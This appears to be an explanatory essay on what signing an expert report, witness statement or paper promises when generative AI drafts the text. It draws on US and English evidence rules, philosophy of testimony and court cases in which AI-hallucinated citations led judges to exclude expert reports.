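# AI-Drafted Text and Personal Attestation in Expert Testimony and Authorship

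## What does a person promise by signing a report, a statement or a paper?

An attestation is a named person's formal assurance that a text states what they know or think, given so that others can rely on it and hold them to it. Courts and research journals depend on attestations. A judge who has never been inside a chemical plant decides a case about one partly on an engineer's signed report. A doctor changes a treatment after reading about a trial that strangers ran and put their names to. Neither can repeat the work, so both rely on the signer, who is the expert, witness or author whose name is on the text, whoever wrote it.

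People have long signed text that someone else wrote. Lawyers draft statements for witnesses, and professional medical writers draft papers for physicians. Signers can now also use AI drafting, in which generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces or rewords the text they sign. That text can be competent, and even correct, when the signer has not composed it, reasoned it through or checked it. Whether this undermines the attestation depends on what the signature promised.

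In an invented case, the stem of a shut-off valve in a chemical plant snaps, nobody can close the line, and a tank overflows. The plant's owner sues the valve's manufacturer. An operator who was on shift gives a statement about what she saw. An engineer examines the broken stem, sends a piece to a laboratory, reads the maintenance log and signs a report. In her opinion, a crack started at a machining flaw and grew under repeated load (metal fatigue) until the stem broke. The manufacturer replies that the plant's workers overtightened the valve. Some years later, a team of materials scientists publishes a paper on fatigue in stems of this type.

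### Four promises

The signatures in this story can carry four different promises:

- Truth: the content is true as far as the signer knows.
- Ownership: the knowledge or opinion is the signer's own.
- Method: the signer reached it in the way the text states.
- Answerability: the signer will answer for the text, both by explaining it under questioning and by bearing the consequences if it is false.

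A signer can keep some of these promises and break others. Suppose the engineer never looks at the stem and instead copies the view of a trusted colleague, who happens to be right. Her conclusion is true, but her account of examining the stem is false and the opinion is hardly her own. If she examines the stem with great care but gets the cause wrong, she has kept all four promises, though her client may still lose.

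The formal instruments differ in which promises they spell out. In the United States, the U.S. Code's section on *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (28 U.S.C. 1746) lets a person replace a sworn affidavit with a signed and dated declaration "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct". The signer promises that the statement is true and agrees to answer for it. Prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury even though nobody swore an oath, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, which cites a 1991 appeals decision. The formula doesn't mention who chose the words. Congress was stricter in an older statute on depositions, which the Code still reprints in its notes. It required the testimony to be written down by the presiding officer, by someone under the officer's personal supervision or by the witness in the officer's presence,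 "and by no other person".

The English rule for experts is stricter. Practice Direction 35, which supplements the Civil Procedure Rules, requires every expert to end a report with a statement of truth. The expert confirms having made clear which facts are "within my own knowledge and which are not", and that those within their own knowledge are true. The expert also declares that the opinions "represent my true and complete professional opinions", which explicitly claims them as the expert's own. For facts that came from other people, the expert promises only to have marked them as such. A "true" professional opinion is most naturally one that the expert really holds. An engineer who sincerely but wrongly blames fatigue has therefore signed truthfully, while one who blames fatigue but privately suspects the workers has not, even if fatigue turns out to be the cause.

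The body of the same Practice Direction sets out what the expert promises about method. The report must list the literature the expert relied on, name whoever carried out any test or measurement, give that person's qualifications, and say whether the expert supervised the work. The statement of truth also makes the expert answerable, because it ends with a warning that a court may punish for contempt anyone who makes a false statement "without an honest belief in its truth". According to RICS, the surveyors' professional body, the Ministry of Justice added this warning after the case of Dr Zafar, a medical expert. Berney-Edwards's *Change to the Statement of Truth in Civil Proceedings* dates the change to 1 October 2020.

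### Three kinds of signer

The operator is a witness of fact, someone who reports what they saw, heard or did, and ownership is nearly all she promises. Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Need for Personal Knowledge*, bars a witness from testifying to a matter without evidence "sufficient to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge" of it. The committee that drafted the rule explained that a witness to something perceptible must have had the opportunity to observe it and must actually have observed it. If the operator writes that the stem snapped at 3.10 a.m., but knows this only because the shift supervisor told her, she is the wrong person to sign that sentence, even though it may be true. Her promise of method is hard to separate from ownership, since the only acceptable method is having been there. Rule 701 also confines a lay witness's opinions, such as "the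 wheel felt stiff", to what the witness perceived.

None of this obliges the operator to write her own sentences. The full Federal Rules, as published by the U.S. Courts, contain an exception for old records. If a witness once knew something but can no longer recall it well, a court may hear a record that the witness "made or adopted" when the memory was fresh, provided that it accurately reflects what the witness knew. A witness who adopts a record reviews and signs words that someone or something else composed, and so takes them as their own. The witness must do this while still able to compare the words with the memory.

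Different rules apply to the engineer. The comment to the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 602. Lack of Personal Knowledge*, the state's version of the federal rule, describes experts as the only exception to the requirement of firsthand knowledge. Federal Rule 703 allows an expert to base an opinion on facts that someone else gathered, and those facts need not be admissible if experts in the field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. vLex's *Opinion Based on Nonrecord Facts* explains that the drafters wanted the courtroom to match ordinary practice, where a physician often bases a diagnosis on radiology and toxicology reports that other people wrote. The engineer may likewise use the laboratory's hardness figures without having run the test.

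What she must own is the opinion, and the path from the figures to the opinion. Rule 702 puts the burden on the party that calls her. That party must show it to be more likely than not that her specialized knowledge will help the court, that her testimony rests on sufficient facts, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that her opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them to the case. Rule 705 then permits her to state the opinion and her reasons without first setting out the underlying data, but the other side can make her disclose the data in cross-examination. The whole arrangement presupposes someone who can be asked. (A separate rule of civil procedure requires that the witness prepare and sign the written report.)

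The materials scientists do not swear an oath. The journal and custom determine what an author's name on a paper means. For example, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) makes accountability for the work a condition of authorship. Method matters most for a paper because readers cannot cross-examine the team and use the methods section to judge the result or repeat the experiment. Ownership is divided: one author ran the microscope, another fitted the curves, and possibly no single author could defend every paragraph. Answerability usually means a correction, a retraction or a damaged reputation, and seldom a court case.

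### Why readers rely on a signature

Philosophers of testimony, who study what people learn from the word of others, have offered two broad accounts of why a hearer may believe a speaker.

On one account, a speaker's word is evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. The judge reasons that trained engineers who face penalties for lying seldom sign falsehoods about valves, that this engineer has signed, and that the stem therefore probably failed from fatigue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a demanding version called reductionism. It requires the hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. Much of court procedure fits this picture, since qualifications, stated methods and cross-examination all give the judge reasons to trust or doubt a witness. But the judge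 meets the strict demand only in part, because the court also learns of the engineer's qualifications from documents and somebody's word.

On the other account, a signature is an assurance. Moran (2005) argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a person who explicitly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes the utterance a reason to believe. Believing the speaker therefore differs from believing the statement. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, similarly distinguishes presenting a hearer with evidence from inviting the hearer's trust, which he describes as "taking part of that responsibility onto my own shoulders".

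The argument for distinguishing assurance from evidence is based on intention. A fingerprint on a door is evidence even if its owner left it by accident, but an assurance counts only because the speaker meant to give it. Signatures fit this argument rather well. If the manufacturer's lawyers found an unsigned draft in the engineer's wastepaper basket, they might learn a good deal about what she thinks, but she would not have assured them of anything.

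The best-known objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jennifer Lackey, concerns an eavesdropper. A friend assures you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The assurance was given only to you. Yet if you and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and judge testimony equally well, your belief seems no better founded than hers, so the assurance appears to add nothing. Some defenders respond by adding conditions, such as that the speaker must also be reliable. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Lackey replies that once the speaker is required to be reliable, it is no longer clear what the assurance contributes.

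This is a strong objection to assurance as a source of justified belief, but a weaker one to assurance as a source of rights. An English expert must address the report to the court, and a journalist who later reads it in the file may have as good a reason to believe it as the judge has. But the court can punish the expert, the opposing party can question her, and a judge who is challenged can refer the challenger back to her, while the journalist can do none of these things. The two accounts are also linked in practice, because the penalty for a false assurance deters experts from giving one, which is part of why an assurance is good evidence.

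Someone who treats a signature purely as evidence will judge AI drafting by how often the resulting texts are true. If a strong model plus a quick human check is right more often than a tired engineer, then on this view the AI-drafted report is better. Someone who treats a signature as an assurance will ask instead whether a person has really taken responsibility for what the text asserts.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the second line of thought in *The Testimony Gap*, concluding that machines cannot assert anything or testify. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting a claim means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and to act as if it were true. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no notion of fetching a favourite toy and running, says the words without making the claim. Their other premise, which is widely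 held, is that machines cannot bear moral responsibility. In their view, a machine's output can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for it. They also warn that people may end up answering for claims they never asserted.

Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion seems too strong as a general thesis about reasons. A pressure gauge asserts nothing, yet an engineer has good reason to believe it if its readings have matched a reference instrument for years. They could reply that someone made and calibrated the gauge and stands behind it, but the engineer's reason appears to come from the track record and would remain if the maker went out of business. The argument is much more persuasive as a description of what an attestation needs. A court that wanted only a reliable output could consult the model directly, but it asks for a signature because it also wants someone it can hold responsible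 for the claim.

A related dispute is whether readers should care about the thinking behind a text if the text is good. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that when two people think differently but publish identical words, the difference still matters, because readers want to engage with the mind that produced the words. It found no such mind behind a language model's text as of 2025. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, similarly worries that the models sometimes separate words from human thought and so erode accountability. The point is arguable for a poem or a proof, but it is close to decisive for the valve report, because if two engineers sign identical reports and only one of them examined the stem, only that one has kept her word about method.

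### Who speaks, and who composes

In ordinary use, the word "speaker" covers several roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman separated in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The "animator" physically utters the words, the "author" selects the sentiments and the wording, and the "principal" is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". One person often fills all three roles, but institutions routinely split them. Goffman's examples include a person reading a deposition aloud, and an interpreter translating a speech that the speaker is committed to but had someone else write.

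In Goffman's terms, every signer claims to be the principal. A signer who uses AI drafting keeps that role but gives up some of the author's. Goffman's author, unlike a journal's, is simply whoever composes the text, which includes choosing both the wording and the sentiments. The signer therefore gives up much less by leaving only the wording of an opinion to the AI than by leaving it the opinion itself.

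### Five levels of drafting help

A five-level scale makes the difference easier to see. It ranks the model's contributions by kind, regardless of how much or how well it writes, and one report can mix several levels.

1. Spelling, transcription and format. The engineer dictates her observations at the bench, and software types them up and adds headings. The main risk is to truth, through slips. "No beach marks" (the curved lines that fatigue often leaves on a broken surface) might lose its "no". She knows what she said, so a careful reading should catch this.

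2. Rewording. She writes that the marks "are consistent with fatigue", and the model returns a smoother sentence in which they "show" fatigue. This endangers truth and ownership together, because the stronger claim was never her opinion. Under the English rules a lost qualification is a specific breach: an expert who cannot give an opinion without qualification must state the qualification.

3. Drafting from the signer's notes. She supplies forty lines of notes and the laboratory's results, and gets back ten pages. Notes have gaps, and a model may fill them with what reports of this kind usually contain, for instance an examination under an electron microscope when she used a hand lens. Method is now the promise most at risk. For the operator the same habit is more serious, since a detail that the model adds to her statement is one of which she has no personal knowledge.

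4. Supplying reasons or sources. The engineer concludes that fatigue broke the stem, and the model contributes an argument that overtightening would have left a different surface, along with a study of the alloy. The argument may be excellent, but it played no part in how she reached her view. To present it as her reason breaks the promise of method and weakens ownership. So does listing the study as literature on which she relied, if she has not read it. If the study is a hallucinated citation, a reference the model invented to a work that does not exist, truth goes as well.

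5. Supplying the conclusion. She uploads the photographs, the log and the test results, asks why the stem broke, and signs the answer. Ownership is in the greatest danger here, since her own opinion may amount to no more than a belief that the model is probably right. She can still repair this. If she goes back to the stem, tests the fatigue explanation against the rival one and comes to accept it on grounds she can state, the opinion is hers, just as it would be if a colleague had suggested it over lunch. She must then describe the work in the order in which it happened.

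Unlike the other promises, answerability partly survives at every level, because the engineer's signature exposes her to penalties however little she contributed. But the English warning about contempt covers only false statements made without an honest belief in their truth, and an engineer who trusts the model may honestly believe everything it wrote about the valve. Her exposure would then depend on the sentence in which she confirms that the opinions are her own. The other part of answerability, the ability to explain, weakens once the model begins to supply reasons. By the fifth level, she may be unable to tell the court why the stem broke, even though it can still punish her.

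## May an expert sign words that another person drafted?

US federal courts have argued for about thirty years over how much of an expert's report a lawyer may write. They generally let an expert sign words that someone else wrote, as long as the substance came from the expert. Judges have begun to apply the same law to reports that a chatbot drafted.

*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, covers discovery, the pre-trial stage at which each side in a lawsuit can compel the other to hand over documents and information. It requires a party that hires an expert to testify to give the other side a written report "prepared and signed by the witness", and the argument is over the word "prepared". The report must contain every opinion the expert will express, the reasons for it, and the facts or data the expert considered,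 as well as the expert's recent publications, earlier testimony and fee. If a report breaks the rule, Rule 37 keeps the evidence out unless the failure was harmless or substantially justified.

Rule 26 does not define "prepared". The committee that drafted the requirement explained in a 1993 note that lawyers may assist, and that "with experts such as automobile mechanics, this assistance may be needed". A mechanic who knows why the brakes failed may not know that he must list his past court appearances. But the committee added that the report should reflect the testimony the witness will give. The report requirement also applies only to experts whom a party hires or employs to testify. For others, such as a doctor who treated the plaintiff, the party can supply a summary, which the doctor does not have to prepare.

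### Where the courts drew the line

The early decisions that Judge Payne collected in *Trigon Insurance v. United States* (2001) allowed experts a good deal of help with their reports. In *Marek v. Moore*, a 1997 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, an expert named Brazeal wrote a report and gave it to the lawyers who had hired him. They expanded parts of it with his permission and sent the new version, unsigned, to the other side. Brazeal then testified that he had not prepared the final report. The judge refused to strike it because the two versions differed too little to matter and there was no sign that the lawyers had dominated him. The test was whether he had "freely authorized and adopted" the opinions as his own.

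In the same year, a federal court in Indiana accepted a disclosure that lawyers had put together (*Indiana Insurance v. Hussey Seating*). The expert had written the main parts himself, nine opinion reports and his work papers, and the lawyers had added material such as a summary of his qualifications.

In *Manning v. Crockett* (1999), a judge in the Northern District of Illinois declined to exclude a report signed by the plaintiffs' expert, although it was "remarkably similar" to the complaint their lawyers had filed. The defence had not shown that the expert lacked significant personal involvement in preparing the report. But the judge wrote that a lawyer may not make up an opinion "from whole cloth" and then ask the expert to adopt it, and that preparing a report means more than "perusing a report drafted by someone else and signing one's name". Later judges often quote these words against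 ghostwriting.

In *Trigon*, the court also left the burden of proof on the challenger, although the other side had destroyed some of the evidence. The challenger, a health insurer, was suing the United States for a tax refund. The government had hired a consultancy, Analysis Group/Economics, which helped draft the reports of the government's experts and paid the experts' fees. The consultancy and the experts then deleted many of the drafts and e-mails. A court-ordered forensic search recovered hundreds of messages and many of the drafts, but none of those that one expert, Dr. Feldstein, had exchanged with the consultancy. In a surviving fragment, he sent the consultancy some rough text and wrote, "Feel free to totally change it in any way you think best". In another, the consultancy, whose staff were writing the end of his report, told him, "PLEASE DO NOT WORK ON THE END OF YOUR REPORT YET".

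Payne defined ghostwriting as the preparation of a report's substance by someone other than its supposed author, and found that Trigon had not yet proved it. He let the experts testify. Trigon had not asked him to exclude them, because the government would then have hired new ones and started again. But he said he would draw adverse inferences about their testimony and credibility, barred the consultancy from helping to develop the testimony any further, and awarded Trigon its costs arising from the destruction of evidence.

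The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan was much harsher in *Numatics, Inc. v. Balluff, Inc.* (2014). Michael Justice, who ran an industrial networking company, signed a 64-page report, written by the defendants' lawyer, arguing that a patent on a valve-control system was invalid. According to the defendants, Justice spent about eight hours with counsel reviewing the draft and correcting what did not reflect his views. He called his changes "fairly minor" and said he would have boiled the report down to five pages. He had spent two or three hours on 2,600 pages of depositions and could not state the legal elements of obviousness, the ground on which his report repeatedly declared the patent invalid. One section matched the lawyers' earlier court papers down to the punctuation, except that "Balluff understands" had become "I understand". The judge called him a "highly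 qualified puppet" and excluded him, both because the report was not his work and because he could not apply the relevant principles to the facts.

Who typed the report settles very little. In *Munchkin v. Tomy*, as the law firm Weintraub's *District Court Considers Acceptable Limits to Attorney Participation in Drafting of Expert* (2022) recounts, a technical expert dictated his opinions to counsel, who typed them up and sent them back for his edits. The judge thought this close to the line but would not exclude him for it. (The expert lost anyway, because he kept arguing for readings of the patent that the court had already rejected.)

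In *Fox v. Makin* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine reached the opposite result. A family doctor, Stephen Paulding, had signed a report on whether unvaccinated pupils pose the same risk regardless of why they are unvaccinated. When a lawyer for the state asked at his deposition whether he had written it, he answered, "Not specifically". The plaintiff's lawyer had presented it to him, and he had agreed with it. That lawyer had also supplied all seventeen medical articles behind the report, and Paulding had not looked at all of them in detail. The judge excluded his testimony without deciding whether he was right about the risk. He may well have been right, and he seems to have believed what he signed, since he called it common sense. So an expert can keep the promise of truth, and arguably that of ownership, and still have his testimony excluded because he took no real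 part in working out what the report said.

Judges have tended to let lawyers correct, reword and write up what the expert told them, but to object when the lawyer supplied the reasons, sources or conclusions. These are trial-court rulings, which do not bind other trial judges, and they come only from cases in which the lawyer's role was discovered. The judge in *Numatics* was stricter and would have confined lawyers largely to helping with the rule's formal requirements.

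### The 2010 amendments

Finding out became harder in December 2010. Until then, many courts let the opposing side see an expert's drafts and the lawyer's messages to the expert. Payne thought such documents invaluable, because they show how an opinion evolved and who influenced it. The amended Rule 26 protects drafts "regardless of the form in which the draft is recorded". It also protects communications between the lawyer and the expert, with three exceptions:

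- what the expert is paid
- facts or data that the lawyer provided and the expert considered
- assumptions that the lawyer provided and the expert relied on.

An opponent who wants more must show that the need is substantial and that there is no other reasonable way to meet it. The committee expected such showings to be rare.

The committee's 2010 note gives practical reasons for the change. It describes lawyers who hired one set of experts to consult candidly and another to testify, and experts who worked awkwardly to leave nothing for the other side to find. Stephen Easton, a law professor and former litigator, had opposed the change in a 2009 letter that U.S. Courts published. He pointed out that the lawyer pays the expert and usually chooses which facts the expert sees. He argued that jurors choosing between two well-qualified experts need to know how much each lawyer influenced the testimony,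 and that they learn this only from cross-examination. But trial lawyers avoid asking questions unless they already know the answers. If discovery cannot reveal the lawyer's role, nobody will ask about it in court, and a lawyer can play "a ventriloquist putting words into the expert's mouth". Easton added that a lawyer who gave an expert all the facts and let the expert work freely would get no credit for it.

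Easton was partly right. In *Smith v. City of Chicago* (Northern District of Illinois, 2022), a DNA expert first testified that he had typed his whole report. After seeing some e-mails, he accepted that the plaintiff's lawyers might have suggested some of the wording. The defendants asked the judge to make the plaintiff identify the passages the expert had not written. The judge refused, because the identity of the typist is not a fact, data or an assumption that an expert relies on. He suggested that he might rule differently if lawyers had written so much that the expert could no longer identify what he had considered. Another judge in the same district had ordered this kind of disclosure in 2018, after finding that someone else had typed almost half of the report's statement of facts. A judge in Indiana refused to order it later in 2018.

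Still, who wrote the reports in *Numatics* and *Fox* came to light after 2010. In each case a lawyer asked the expert at a deposition who had written the report, and the expert answered frankly. In *Numatics* the opponents could also compare the report with the court papers it copied. An AI-drafted report may not match any document on the court file, and whether opponents can obtain the expert's prompts is a separate question, so they may have to rely on the expert's candour.

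### Borrowed judgment

An expert can write every word of a report and still be passing on someone else's opinion. The usual authority is *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago. Dura wanted CTS to share the cost of cleaning up polluted groundwater. Its expert, a hydrogeologist, testified that water from beneath CTS's plant flowed to the contaminated wells. He had relied on computer models of the flow built by colleagues at his firm, and he admitted that he was no expert in such models. Dura offered statements from the modellers too late, and the court upheld the exclusion of both the statements and the expert's testimony. Judge Posner wrote that an expert may use assistants, who normally need not testify. The expert may not rely on them in this way when they exercise professional judgment that he cannot assess, because a scientist may not be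 "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty".

The valve engineer in the invented case can therefore use the laboratory's hardness figures, because she knows how to interpret and question them. She could not present a colleague's simulation of the growing crack, even in her own words, if she couldn't judge whether its assumptions were sensible.

Criminal courts in the United States apply a stricter version of this principle, because the Constitution gives the accused a right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts, who never appeared in court, to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the accused was entitled to question the analysts. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had certified a driver's blood-alcohol level was on unpaid leave,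 so the prosecution instead called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had neither performed nor watched the test. The Court rejected this too, because the colleague could not answer questions about what the absent analyst had done.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an analyst who had tested suspected drugs had left the laboratory. A second analyst read her notes and report and gave what the state called his own independent opinion. Arizona argued that he had mentioned her findings only to explain how he reached it. The Supreme Court replied that her findings supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was in effect using her statements as evidence. It sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether her records were the kind of statement that the right to confront witnesses covers. These rulings protect only criminal defendants and concern statements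 by people, so they do not establish a right to confront a machine.

English courts approach this question through the expert's independence. In *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), a dispute over whether a ship's owners had deliberately wrecked it, Mr Justice Cresswell listed experts' duties in terms that English courts still cite. The first is that expert evidence should be the expert's independent product, "uninfluenced as to form or content by the exigencies of litigation". He took these words from *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), a birth-injury case in which a barrister had "settled", or finalised, two professors' joint report.

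The English phrase "form or content" sounds stricter than the American rule because it covers the wording as well as the opinion. But Practice Direction 35 now says only that the evidence should be the expert's independent product, free from the pressures of litigation, and English courts apply their preference for a witness's own words only to witnesses of fact. Using a chatbot does not in itself put an expert under pressure to help the client, but a report whose reasoning came from a chatbot is hard to describe as the expert's independent product.

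### If a lawyer's draft, why not a machine's?

An expert who wants to sign an AI draft can build an argument from these cases. It rests on adoption:

1. An expert may sign a report that a lawyer drafted, after reviewing it and agreeing with it.
2. The expert's review makes this acceptable, and it does not matter who the drafter was.
3. An expert can review a machine's draft as well as a lawyer's.
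4. Therefore, an expert may sign a report that a machine drafted, after reviewing it and agreeing with it.

The first premise is broader than what the courts have allowed. Justice reviewed his lawyer's draft for a day and Paulding agreed with his lawyer's draft, but the courts excluded both experts. *Marek*, *Hussey* and *Munchkin* support only the narrower premise that an expert may sign a lawyer's write-up of opinions and reasons that the expert supplied. That premise leads to a narrower conclusion. The valve engineer may let a model turn her forty lines of notes into ten pages if she checks them, but she may not ask it why the stem broke and sign the answer because she found it persuasive.

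These cases don't settle whether she could rescue that second report by going back to the stem and redoing the analysis herself. The test in *Marek* is whether the expert has freely adopted the opinion, which suggests that she could. But the judge in *Manning* objected to drafts that a lawyer wrote "without prior substantive input from an expert", and on a literal reading her work would come too late. The more sensible reading is probably that judges insist on early input because it is good evidence of real work, and would accept other good evidence.

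The second premise fits what judges say they care about. The judge in *Smith v. City of Chicago* followed earlier decisions in asking whose opinions and analysis a report contains, regardless of who wrote it. But the old practice had an unwritten safeguard, because most lawyers know too little about an expert's subject to write the report alone. A lawyer who wants ten pages on metal fatigue usually has to get the content from the engineer, so even a careless engineer has to do some thinking. Patent lawyers can sometimes write a report without the expert, as *Numatics* shows, and so could the consultants in *Trigon*. A language model can do so on almost any subject, so it resembles those consultants more than the lawyer helping a mechanic with his paperwork.

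On the third premise, the cases offer hardly any evidence about how well people review drafts, and there is some reason for doubt. An expert knows which side her client's lawyer favours and can watch for that bias, but a model's mistakes need not favour anyone, so it is harder to guess where they are.

The strongest objection to the argument's second premise is that a court can question and punish a human drafter but not a chatbot, which cannot testify under oath or lose a licence to practise. Payne, for example, ordered depositions of the consultancy's staff about the missing files and barred the firm from the case. In *Numatics*, the judge questioned the defendants' lawyer at a hearing until she acknowledged that she had written the first draft.

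This is a good reply, but it covers less ground than it seems to. Since 2010 the rules have barred most questions about communications between lawyer and expert, so in an ordinary case the opposing side can't examine the human drafter either. The lawyer's duties are also limited. Under Rule 26, a lawyer who signs a disclosure certifies that it is complete and correct after a reasonable inquiry, but the clause lists only initial and pre-trial disclosures, not expert reports. Lawyers do have a general duty not to offer evidence they know to be false, but they also owe loyalty to a client, which is why judges distrusted their drafts. If the engineer supplied the substance and can defend every sentence, the court seems to lose nothing when a machine writes the sentences instead of a lawyer.

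The reply is much stronger when the draft contains judgment the signer lacks. Dura could have solved its problem by naming the modellers as witnesses in time, and a prosecutor can often call the analyst who ran the test. But if the engineer's report depends on an AI model's reasoning about how the crack grew, and she cannot assess that reasoning, her client has nobody else to call. The developer could send an employee to explain how the company trained the model, but that employee would know nothing about the valve.

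## What have courts done with expert reports drafted by AI?

US judges have thrown out AI-drafted expert evidence in several cases since 2023, usually after the other side found a plainly false statement in it, most often a hallucinated citation. Judges have said much less about experts who sign a model's reasoning without being able to defend it. The most notorious chatbot-written report, from a 2026 Texas trial, went to a jury, and juries do not give reasons for their verdicts.

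### False sources

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a comedian and a state legislator asked a federal court in Minnesota to block a state law against deepfakes (fake AI-generated media) meant to injure a candidate or sway an election. They argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied with declarations from two professors who study misinformation, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford. Hancock's declaration, which he signed under penalty of perjury, cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

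After the plaintiffs complained of fabricated material, Hancock filed a second declaration explaining how he had written the first. The law firm Dechert and The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* both quote from it. The errors arose in these steps:

1. Hancock used Google Scholar and GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to put together a list of citations.
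2. He wrote bullet points for his argument and typed "[cite]" where a reference belonged, to remind himself to add it later.
3. He asked GPT-4o to turn the bullet points into a short paragraph.
4. GPT-4o returned finished prose in which invented references had replaced the placeholders.
5. He pasted the text into his Word document and edited it, "extensively" by his own account, but did not notice the new references.
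6. He did not run the citations through the reference software that he normally uses for academic articles.

A research assistant who found "[cite]" in a draft would probably have asked what belonged there. A language model generates likely text, and the likely text at that spot in an academic paragraph is a reference. Hancock had asked for the third level of drafting help, a draft from his notes. He also got the fourth without noticing, because the model supplied sources he had not chosen.

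In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*. She believed his explanation and allowed that his points might be accurate, but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that he had taken less care over a document signed under penalty of perjury than he takes over his academic articles.

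Ellison wanted to file a corrected version but needed the judge's permission because his deadline had passed. Hancock insisted that the corrections would not alter his conclusions. The plaintiffs' lawyers used this against him, writing in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) that he treated citations like ornaments on a Christmas tree, as "interchangeable flourishes". If he could cite a different study for the same sentence, the first study was presumably never his reason for writing it. The point is sharp but perhaps a little unfair, since scholars who know a field well often write down what they know and look up the reference afterwards.

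Provinzino had decided to disregard Hancock's testimony, so she denied as moot the request to correct it. She added that courts do not excuse lawyers who cite invented authorities and that experts should face the same consequences.

She accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the false citations. But she reminded its lawyers that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes them personally responsible for checking what they file, through an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She suggested that this may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI to draft their declarations and what they did to verify the output. Brewster, in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, calls this a significant shift, because courts have traditionally let lawyers rely on an expert's opinion without much checking. So far it is only a suggestion, although the *Kohls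 v. Ellison* entry in Legal AI Governance's online case tracker already describes it as a requirement.

*Judge Excludes Expert Over AI Fabrications, Denies Injunction Of Deepfake Law* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Provinzino refused to block the law even though she had excluded Hancock's testimony. Only one of the two plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the claim, and that plaintiff had not shown the kind of harm an injunction requires. The Legal AI Governance tracker records that the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed on 9 February 2026. The tracker lists the affirmance under the exclusion order, but the plaintiffs had reason to appeal the denial of the injunction, not the exclusion they had won. The affirmance is therefore poor evidence that appeals judges approve of excluding an expert over hallucinated citations.

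The same kind of error had far worse consequences for the plaintiff in *LeDouxx v. Outliers*. *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, describes a series of rulings by the federal court in Tacoma. In January 2026 the court excluded one set of experts on procedural grounds and noted in passing that at least one of their reports contained hallucinated citations. In July it sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations across at least five filings. The lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, which she said she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not checked the citations.

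The defendants then asked for summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial when the other side lacks the evidence to win. The plaintiff answered with another expert's report. In August the court found multiple hallucinated citations in the new report, repeated Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility, and excluded the report as inherently unreliable under Rule 702. That left the plaintiff with too little evidence, and the court dismissed her claims for good.

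When an expert signs a report that a lawyer and two AI tools helped produce, it raises the question of whether the substance came from the expert, which courts also ask about lawyer-drafted reports. According to NWSidebar, the false citations were enough for exclusion, so the court did not need to answer that question.

The ruling in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (May 2025) was much milder. The two sides in this copyright case disagreed about how large a sample of prompts and outputs to hand over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, filed an expert declaration that cited a real article but gave it a made-up title and listed two authors who had never worked together. A person had found the article with a Google search, and the link in the declaration led to it. Anthropic's lawyers called the error an honest mistake and admitted that Claude had formatted at least three of the citations.

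Drug and Device Law Blog, which defence lawyers write, quotes the judge as finding the matter "serious" but less grave than it had first appeared. The judge struck out one paragraph and counted the error against the credibility of the rest. The error occurred at the lowest level of drafting help, where the model only had to place commas and italics correctly.

Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, conclude from such cases that greater errors bring greater penalties. *Kohls* and *Concord* fit this pattern reasonably well. In *Kohls*, Hancock vouched for articles that did not exist, while in *Concord*, Anthropic's expert cited a real article incorrectly.

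Their third example, *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, supports them less because the court never ruled on the expert. The case was a fraud suit over charges to Medicare and Medicaid. The plaintiffs' expert revealed at his deposition that ChatGPT had helped to draft his report, which was apparently full of misquotations and miscitations. The plaintiffs asked to replace him, and the defendants asked the court to exclude him and award them costs. The court put the case on hold in August 2025 and dismissed it in September, without objection from either side.

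How much exclusion harms a client also depends on how much the client needs the expert. Minnesota kept its law in force without Hancock's testimony. The plaintiff in *LeDouxx* lost her whole claim, although she may not have known how her lawyer and the expert produced the report.

### Work the expert could not vouch for

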